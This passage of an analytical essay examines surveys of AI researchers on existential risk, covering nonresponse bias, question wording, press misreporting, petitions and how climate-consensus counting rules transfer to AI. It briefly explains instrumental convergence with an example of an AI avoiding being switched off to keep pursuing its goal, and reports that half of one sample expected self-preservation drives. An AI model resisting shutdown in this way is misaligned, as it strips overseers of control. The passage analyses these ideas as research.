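According to Scientific American, the headlines were all variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The answers were less specific than that, because every question in the table also covers outcomes other than extinction, such as people surviving with no say in their future. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% was for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters they had in mind.

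A probability also has no natural dividing line between agreeing and disagreeing, so anyone reporting the share of worried researchers has to pick a threshold. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. A journalist could accurately report either that most AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe or that about nine in ten put it below 25%. Many respondents were also both optimistic and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

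### Where the silence went

Each extinction question has far fewer answers than the survey had participants because AI Impacts gave each question to only some of them, to keep the survey short. Some readers have assumed that most respondents skipped the extinction questions, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question.

The 38% figure comes from the long-run question, which respondents could not skip. A researcher with no opinion about how superhuman machines would turn out had to enter five numbers that added up to 100 or abandon the survey, for which AI Impacts was paying $50.

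Very few respondents skipped the question (item non-response), so nearly all the missing answers come from researchers who didn't take part in the survey at all (unit non-response). Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 15,681 (85%) are missing from the results. Anyone could learn more about the abstracts that stated no position in Cook's study by reading them, but the missing researchers gave no answers to examine.

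The survey by Grace and colleagues had a reply rate of 15%, which was lower than the 25% to 31% of the four climate surveys but not unusual for its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median reply rate was 26% and the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The University College London survey of AI researchers had a reply rate of 4%. A low reply rate does not by itself distort the results, and 2,778 people would be plenty if they were a random selection. The results would be distorted if people's opinions about AI affected whether they replied.

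### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

AI Impacts tried to keep recipients' opinions from affecting whether they responded. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial in which the team offered payment to 1,003 people and not to another 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

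A curious recipient could still have worked out what the survey would ask about, because the invitation named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace had tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. They made no clear difference to the reply rate, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

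The critics quoted in Scientific American objected for different reasons. Dietterich had refused because of the questions. He particularly disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts, and said that almost any answer given on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking her to do more work. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it, calling the extinction questions baseless speculation that named no mechanism.

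Only Dietterich's kind of refusal would bias the results towards concern, and it is hard to say how common it was. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, which is far too few to generalise from. Two of them said they wanted to prevent harm that they expected from such research. The reasons given included worries that it would help campaigns to slow AI down and that long-term risks would draw attention from present problems.

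Grace's main argument is that hardly anyone quit after seeing the questions, since 95% of the people who answered at least one reached the end. If researchers who thought the risk absurd were refusing to take part, one might expect many others like them to start the survey, learn its topic and quit.

The drop-out figures are weaker evidence than they look, because people who have already begun a paid survey have a reason to finish it even if they dislike the questions. Van Erven, for example, objected and still took part. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, most of them presumably for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. Even if all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people giving 5% or more would have fallen only from 58% to 49%. But we can infer little from the drop-out figures about the much larger number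 who never opened the survey.

The 2022 survey provides a rough check, because only 73% of participants finished it. If the people who quit were mostly unconcerned, average concern should have fallen in 2023, when almost everyone finished. The mean answer to the long-run question did fall, from 14% to 9%, but the mean for the most general extinction question barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the surveys also differed in other ways and ChatGPT came out between them.

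For a more direct comparison, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Some groups were clearly underrepresented:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, but industry and academia had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions.
- Women were 66% as common, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions. They made up only about a tenth of either group.
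- Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America, so a better balance would have raised the estimate of risk if anything.

Mitchell had correctly guessed that senior people would be less likely to reply. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. But those who did take part answered much like everyone else, and 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

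Such checks can find a bias only if it is linked to a trait that can be looked up. If sceptical professors delete the email and worried professors with the same jobs and citation counts answer it, the comparison will miss the bias. Cook's team had the same difficulty with the authors who rated their own papers.

Grace accepts that people who work on existential risk were probably more likely to take part, but points out that there are not many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had given at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, excluding them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 38% to about 31%, and would probably not change the median. This addresses the suspicion that too many enthusiasts took part, but many sceptics may still have stayed away,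 and no analysis of the people who replied can show how many did.

Some bias towards concern therefore seems likely, though there is no good evidence that it was large. Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents answer differently. Sending one question to a random sample of those who had not replied would also help. Stenhouse's team learned a lot from a similar step, emailing meteorologists who had said that too little was known.

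### Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject

AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and gave an example for each of the five answers. The example for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and for "a little" it was "It has come up in conversation a few times". Among people who chose either answer, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

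AI Impacts takes this as strong evidence that people worried about AI did not create the headline figure. Someone who cannot remember ever thinking about a subject is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about it, or to recognise the organisers. The argument is good. It shows that a median of 5% does not depend on people already engaged with AI risk, and it undermines the old assumption that only a small group in the field takes the danger seriously.

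But the result can also be a reason to doubt the survey. If researchers who have never considered a question give the same answer as those who have, the answer may not depend much on considering it. Respondents may choose five per cent simply to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The median answer has barely changed, which gives this reading some support. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although between the last two surveys the date by which respondents expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. If respondents had reasoned carefully about the danger, their estimates would probably have changed too, though not necessarily, since a person can expect a technology sooner without thinking it any more dangerous.

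Other evidence suggests that respondents were not just picking a conventional number. The middle half of the answers to the most general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, so many people chose numbers well away from 5%. In a 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five long-run outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%.

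A median can also hide differences between groups when most people answer in round numbers. Suppose 45% of one group answer 1%, 30% answer 5% and 25% answer 20%, while in a second group 25% answer 1%, 30% answer 5% and 45% answer 20%. The second group is much more worried, but both have a median of 5%. Matching medians therefore do not show that people who had thought about the subject held the same opinions as people who had not.

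On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought "a little" or less. Thinking about the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about them, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

The survey's example for the answer "a lot" was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", so people who chose a lower option were in effect saying that they had not. Grace and colleagues report in one table that 1,113 respondents chose one of the top two options and 621 chose one of the bottom two. That table must contain a mistake, because it also shows 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, while another table gives the same group's median as 5%. Even if the two group sizes were swapped, fewer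 than half of the roughly 2,700 respondents claimed to have thought enough to have their own views.

Many of the survey's answers are therefore unexamined opinions, by the respondents' own account. They still carry some information, because people who build AI systems have relevant knowledge. But Dietterich has a point that most people who answer these surveys are not doing a careful risk analysis. It is fair to say that concern about AI is common among researchers, but misleading to say that thousands of experts have assessed the risk and found it to be 5%.

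### How much the wording changes the answer

If many respondents had no settled opinion before the survey, small changes in the questions should affect their answers, and some did. People asked about extinction from a failure to control AI gave a mean probability of 19.4%, while those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind gave 16.2%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so its probability cannot be higher. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The most natural explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

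The format of the question also mattered. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one an average of 9%. When AI Impacts asked nearly the same people about extinction or disempowerment alone, the average across the three versions was almost 17%. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as merely "bad" in the five-outcome question, but people may also give an outcome a higher probability when asked about it alone than when it is one of five.

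Questions about timing produced even larger gaps. Respondents expected an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. They treat it as a possible effect of wording, and say that such effects make any single figure an unreliable guide.

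The most extreme example comes from outside the AI profession. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some were simply asked for a probability. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the answers from the two formats were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million.

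If AI researchers were equally suggestible, the 5% median would mean very little. Grace doubts that they are. She thinks someone whose real estimate is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that if 5% really meant almost nothing, the many answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to interpret. She also notes that nobody else seems to have found such a large effect, and that researchers who have thought more about AI risk, and have presumably compared it with other rare dangers, do not give lower numbers.

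The first of these replies is the most convincing, but it assumes that respondents have a real estimate, which they then round. The college graduates probably had no such estimate. A percentage box suggests numbers between 0 and 100, a list of freak accidents suggests much smaller ones, and people with no estimate of their own tend to follow whichever they are shown, so the lower answers are no more trustworthy than the higher ones. The effect is likely to be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities, but running the same experiment on them would be more reliable than guessing.

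In the same project, Karger's team asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The question was narrower than any in the AI Impacts survey because it did not count disempowerment, which may explain why the experts' median was a little below 5%. The narrower wording can't explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, who answered the same question.

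### What researchers know about AI risk

Few surveys show how many researchers have no view. AI Impacts let people answer "I don't understand" to questions about other AI-related dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, but at most 22 of about 1,345 people chose that answer for any one danger. Not understanding a question is also different from having no opinion about it.

Published summaries can also obscure how many respondents were undecided. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Those figures add up to 100%, so they don't include anyone who was unsure. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company.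 In that poll, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic, which leaves 11% who gave another answer or none.

Field instead tested how familiar people were with the subject. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large AI conference, and 111 took part. Most were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers, largely from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Participants rated how well they knew various terms and how much they agreed with nine statements.

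About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract says 78%). Academics agreed about as strongly as the whole sample did, so safety researchers don't account for the result. But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still worth attention, but a headline writer could cite the same people as evidence for either side.

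Many of the AI researchers surveyed did not know the terms that safety researchers use, such as *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. For example, an AI system built to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so it would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

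In Field's study, 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The published table merges those last two groups, so it does not show how many had never come across the term. The abstract misreports these data when it says that only 21% had heard of the idea, and people who quote the study are likely to repeat the mistake.

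Not knowing a term is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it sounds. In the same survey, 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples, though many of them surely do this every day. And 51% of the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some people evidently had an opinion about the idea without knowing its name.

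Field found that people who knew less about safety research were less concerned, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. The link was weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated had a correlation of −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. As with the AI Impacts answers, the reverse is also possible, since people who are less concerned could have less reason to learn about safety research.

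In a small experiment within Field's study, participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. If sceptics simply hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 of the 111 participants reached this stage. A short extract may be too little to change anyone's mind, and with about 20 people per text the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

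## Counts based on what AI researchers volunteer

Researchers can also run a survey that doesn't mention extinction and count how many people bring it up. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. When AI Impacts asked for probabilities less than a year earlier, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Opinion in the field is unlikely to have changed that much that quickly, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in the questions.

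### From 99,516 invitations to about 126 answers

The UCL team collected 43,325 AI papers that appeared in an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
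| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Had their answers analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their top worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |
| Gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk | about 126 | 0.13% |

The article reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The rate is 5.3% counting only those who finished, and 4.3% counting only those whose answers the team used. The team left out 1,058 completed surveys, apparently from people who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. The 15% reported by AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the fairest comparison is with UCL's 7.6%.

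By any of these measures, more than nine in ten of the people invited are missing. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their respondents are not perfectly representative but, unlike AI Impacts, do not report comparing them with the people who didn't reply. We therefore can't tell whether worried researchers were more or less likely to take part.

Another 542 people, 13% of those analysed, left the question about worries blank. In the AI Impacts survey, an average of only 4% of answers per question were missing. Writing a sentence takes more effort than typing a number, which may explain most of the difference, but some people may have left the box empty because nothing worried them.

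### How the team sorted the answers

Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, first sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then revised the list to 51 categories and allowed up to three per answer. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into about 1.4 categories. The article gives no measure of how often two people would have sorted an answer the same way, and Karanam acknowledged in the write-up for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement had shaped the categories.

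The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, but four other categories are closely related to it, so its rank depends on how finely the team divided the subject.

| Category | Share of answers | What one respondent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | That people make high-stakes decisions using AI without knowing that it is aligned with our interests |
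| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | That AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | That humans will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people.)

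The five categories together cover at most 12% of answers, the sum of their separate shares, because one answer can be in several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine another group of categories, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares of those categories add up to 26.8%. If the five categories overlap equally little, they cover about 11% of answers, which is more than any single category in the article.

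Not all of that 11% concerns catastrophe. The person who found AGI "interesting" hardly expressed a worry, and someone who writes about alignment may be thinking of a biased hiring tool. But disempowerment clearly fits AI Impacts' definition of existential risk, and someone who wrote about malicious use may have meant an engineered pandemic. Karanam also noted that more people had written about controlling future AI than about existential risk, and conceded that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

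### Whether the other researchers were unconcerned

The question asked for one worry, so a researcher could be concerned about catastrophic risk and still name something else. Most homeowners insure against fire, but few would name it if asked what worries them most about their house. Most would probably mention damp, the roof or the mortgage.

The UCL survey shows how much difference this makes, because it also let people choose any number of possible negative impacts from a list. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. When the same people had to name one worry, 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy. The figures from the list were about 9 and 16 times as high as those from the open question.

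Multiplying the 3.4% for existential risk by the same factors would give 30% to 55%. This isn't a serious estimate, and the right factor is probably smaller, because extinction is so much worse than fake news that anyone who thought it likely would probably name it first. But a concern can be very common even if few people name it as their top worry.

The AI Impacts survey also listed several dangers and asked how concerning each one was. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge by AI researchers, cites the survey's finding that 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons. But the UCL results have no separate category for this danger.

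Only 1.4% of the UCL respondents' answers, about 52, expressed no worries, such as "Nothing, it's just a software". Even if everyone who left the box blank also meant "nothing", that would be only 14% of the people analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI and only 0.2% were indifferent. But being worried about AI doesn't mean being worried about extinction, and 87% of the UCL sample thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

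The 3.4% is some evidence of how strongly researchers feel. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If they all believed that the way they believe a weather forecast, many more than 3.4% would probably bring it up when asked what worries them most. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about public discussion, describing the seriousness of researchers who talk about AGI as "wildly out of step with" the risk they report in surveys. A reader replied that the post might be reading too much into the survey's probabilities. The UCL answers suggest the reader was right, at least about the many respondents who had hardly thought about the subject.

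About 51% of the UCL sample agreed that AGI is inevitable. Even in this group, only 5% volunteered a worry about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The survey did not ask when respondents expected AGI, and someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to worry about it.

The answers are also old. Tech Brew noted that the team collected them before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Someone whose biggest worry about AI in July 2024 was hallucinations might well answer differently after the events of 2026.

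### Open questions and forced probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they distrust surveys that ask for probabilities. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking everyone for a number hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Such questions also don't let people describe the risks differently. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

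An open question produces far fewer unexamined opinions about the risk than the AI Impacts surveys do, because someone who has never thought about the subject is unlikely to write "human extinction" in an empty box.

However, an open question measures what comes to mind first, which is different from what people believe. News coverage, the respondent's own work and earlier survey questions can all affect this. Replying to critics in Scientific American, Katja Grace said someone should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Answers to an open question cannot show this, so it would be better to use both kinds of question, with the open one first so that the mention of extinction in the other could not influence the answers.

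### How the press reported the 3%

The article's abstract says that 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which is accurate for the people who answered. The headline on Karanam's write-up suggested more loosely that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), then dropped the idea of priority. According to the post, *Nature* had also reported the figure that April, in an article about whether warnings of AI doom are realistic.

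The opposite mistake occurred with the AI Impacts survey. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* says that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but these researchers had only given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Comparison with the 0.3% climate figure

Legates and colleagues got their 0.3% climate figure by counting people who did not volunteer a specific view as not holding it. Claiming that 97% of AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction would repeat this error.

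Silence in the UCL survey is still more informative than silence in a climate abstract. The UCL team asked every respondent what worried them about AI, and extinction would have been a natural answer, whereas nobody had asked a scientist writing an abstract on fish farms what caused global warming. So the survey is good evidence that most respondents had other priorities. The 0.3% isn't good evidence of anything similar about climate scientists, because they were not choosing between human-caused warming and some other claim.

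The UCL results also lack a count of people who reject the concern, whereas the climate abstracts included nine explicit rejections to compare with the 41 endorsements. The UCL categories record only what people worry about. One respondent wrote at length about harmful uses of AI but denied being worried about a "gone-rogue" superintelligence like HAL 9000. The team put this answer under malicious use, where it looks the same as an answer from someone who fears both. Rereading all 3,718 answers for such dismissals would show how the people who volunteered an opinion on existential risk were divided.

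O'Donovan and colleagues used their 43,325 papers only to find authors. If someone rated the abstracts by their position on existential risk, as Cook's team did for warming, nearly all would probably fall under "no position."

### Claims to know what most researchers think

Several people have said that public debate misrepresents AI researchers, though they disagree about how. The UCL team wrote that the wide range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Their survey supports the claim that views vary widely. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the same data, found that researchers do not speak with one voice, which is also a reason not to assume that they are all unconcerned. It also found that they think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

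The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* says that many of the AI researchers and ethicists the journal had spoken to were frustrated by doomsday talk. This may well be true of them, but the passage does not give their number or explain how the journal chose them.

Jacob Coxon made the opposite claim in September 2026 after resigning from Anthropic. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people tone this down for the press but express fear in other settings. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the posts are first-hand evidence about some colleagues, but they don't show how common the belief is, because people are more likely to confide such fears to someone who shares them.

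Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos in which current and former employees of AI companies described their fears. According to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, they called their concerns sincere and said that companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, worried employees have a reason to keep quiet, and counting only those who speak up would understate concern. But Palisade sought out worried people, so the videos aren't evidence of what their colleagues think. Employees at Anthropic could also feel pressure to voice concern, since its chief executive has publicly called for a slower pace.

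The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 at least tried to count. A majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which Sandle takes as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners. In the UCL survey two years earlier, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Opinion may have moved a long way, because wanting to slow or stop is a stronger position than not wanting maximum speed. But the comparison is only useful if the two surveys reached similar people.

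### Signed statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, explaining that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

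A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse a specific statement in public. In one respect this is better evidence than a survey answer, because few people would put their name to a claim about extinction without having thought about it. But the statement doesn't give a probability of extinction, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign.

People also sign the same statement for different reasons. Of the 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, 76 added a personal comment and the other 1,095 gave no reason. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to make it "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, so that everyone knows the others know it too. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties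 of the free world. Each of the three counts as one signature.

Not signing the 2023 statement shows very little about a researcher's views. If 1,000 of the 165,226 authors in UCL's list had signed it, they would be 0.6% of the total, but true agreement could be anywhere from 0.6% to nearly 100%. Survey researchers know whom they invited, but nobody knows how many researchers saw the statement, and those who disagreed with it had no way to say so. The climate signatures that Anderegg's team counted came from statements on both sides.

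Turning a statement into a survey question removes some of these problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two polls that did this with the wording of the 2023 statement. About 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Asking a random sample of AI researchers the same question would also count those who disagree or are undecided, whom a list of signatures leaves out.

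The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, also makes policy depend on a count of experts. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The choice of counting rule could decide whether the ban ends. Suppose that out of 1,000 scientists, 100 think superintelligence would be safe, 50 think it would not and 850 take no position. Agreement that it would be safe is 95% under the no-objection rule, 67% under the position-only rule and 10% under the whole-group rule. The signatories presumably did not mean that the ban should end because most scientists took no position.

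*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China as a first step towards agreeing on when development could safely continue. The survey would ask them what they think the risks are and which methods could best address each one. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but also that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

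## Which climate rules can be used for AI researchers

Each of the three rules gives the true level of agreement if its assumption about papers or people with no stated position is correct. Analysts can test these assumptions, at least roughly, and one that holds for climate scientists may not hold for AI researchers.

| Rule | What it assumes about those with no position | Climate scientists | AI researchers |
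|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only | They agree at the same rate as those who spoke | Roughly true where anyone has checked | Untested, and meaningless for people who have no view |
| No-objection | They accept the claim, because other evidence shows that the field has settled it | Plausible | False, because the field has not settled it |
| Whole-group | They do not agree, because anyone who did had reason to say so | False | False for papers and petitions, partly true for some surveys |

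### Testing the assumptions on AI

The position-only rule worked when Cook's team had climate scientists rate their own papers, since papers whose abstracts stated no position endorsed human-caused warming at nearly the same rate as the others. Nobody has done a comparable check on the 15,681 researchers who did not answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The rule also fails for researchers who have never considered whether AI could end humanity, because they have no opinion to compare with those of the respondents. Climate science hardly had this problem. At best, a position-only figure describes the AI researchers who hold a view, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

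The no-objection rule requires evidence from outside the count that researchers have settled the question. For climate science, that evidence came from the statements of learned societies and the pattern of citations in papers. In AI, the available evidence suggests that the question is open. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. The experts in Field's survey fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may be unable to control.

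Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found a similar division. In one group of respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Another group read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and about 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Neither result suggests that the question is settled enough to count silence as agreement.

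The whole-group rule works only if everyone who agrees had both an opportunity and a reason to say so. When a manager asks twenty engineers in a meeting to raise a hand if they think a bridge is unsafe, and three do, most of the others probably don't think it is unsafe, unless they are afraid of the manager. But an AI researcher writing about image recognition has no reason to mention catastrophic risk, and one who never saw a petition had no opportunity to sign it. The UCL survey came closest to meeting this condition because it asked everyone what worried them, but it asked for only one worry. For AI, the whole-group figure is useful only as a lower bound on the share who agree.

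### How the two questions differ

Recent warming has already happened, so scientists can check explanations of it against measurements. A brighter sun, for example, should warm the upper atmosphere as well as the lower, while extra carbon dioxide should cool the upper atmosphere, and instruments have recorded that cooling. Nobody can yet compare a forecast of an AI catastrophe with the outcome. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. Unanimous agreement on the probability of an AI catastrophe would therefore be weaker evidence than unanimous agreement on the cause of warming.

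Survey answers given as probabilities also have no equivalent of a climate paper that rejects the claim. In the 2023 survey, about a fifth of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%. A 10% threshold would group them with respondents who answered zero, though someone who sees a 7% chance of human extinction can hardly be said to reject the risk.

In the climate surveys, specialists were the least likely to be undecided. But O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a new technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If that is true of AI, leaving out everyone who answers "nobody knows" may discard some of the best-informed respondents, whereas in the climate surveys the same step mostly removed people who knew less.

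Climate scientists stopped discussing the cause of warming because most of them thought they knew the answer, whereas many AI researchers have said nothing about extinction because they have not considered the question. In the climate literature, the whole-group figure fell as authors began to take the human role for granted. In AI, it could rise even if nobody who already had an opinion changed it. Suppose that 40% of researchers have thought about the risk and half of them are concerned, which is 20% of the whole group. If another 40% then think about it and half of them are also concerned, the figure doubles to 40%.

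### Pressures on speaking

Sceptical climate scientists seem to have been less likely than their colleagues to state their position in abstracts, but more likely to state it in the media. Among AI researchers, it is hard to guess which side is less likely to state its position. People who work on AI safety seem keen to be counted. AI Impacts says a handful of people have written to check that colleagues interested in safety had received a survey invitation. Some researchers on the other side refuse to take part because they dislike the purpose of such surveys.

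AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who didn't reply had refused because of their opinions, though it doubts that the share is so high. Suppose that 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, that a tenth of the missing researchers are sceptics who refused, and that the rest resemble the respondents. The true figure would then be about 37%. Refusals on this scale would lower the figure only slightly, but the poll is too small to show how common they were.

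Worried researchers may have reasons to keep quiet too. If more than half of a researcher's colleagues think that fears about AI come largely from misunderstanding, voicing such a fear could make the researcher look ill-informed. Money is another pressure, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology with a political or financial stake in it. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down the danger, while someone whose job is to reduce the danger has a reason to play it up. Either may be sincere, but an analyst who corrects for only one of these pressures is in effect choosing which way to move the result.

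### A worked example

Suppose a team invites 1,000 AI researchers to a survey and 150 reply. Sixty of them give at least a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These proportions are close to those in the 2023 survey.

| Rule | Calculation | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Position-only | 60 ÷ 150 | 40% |
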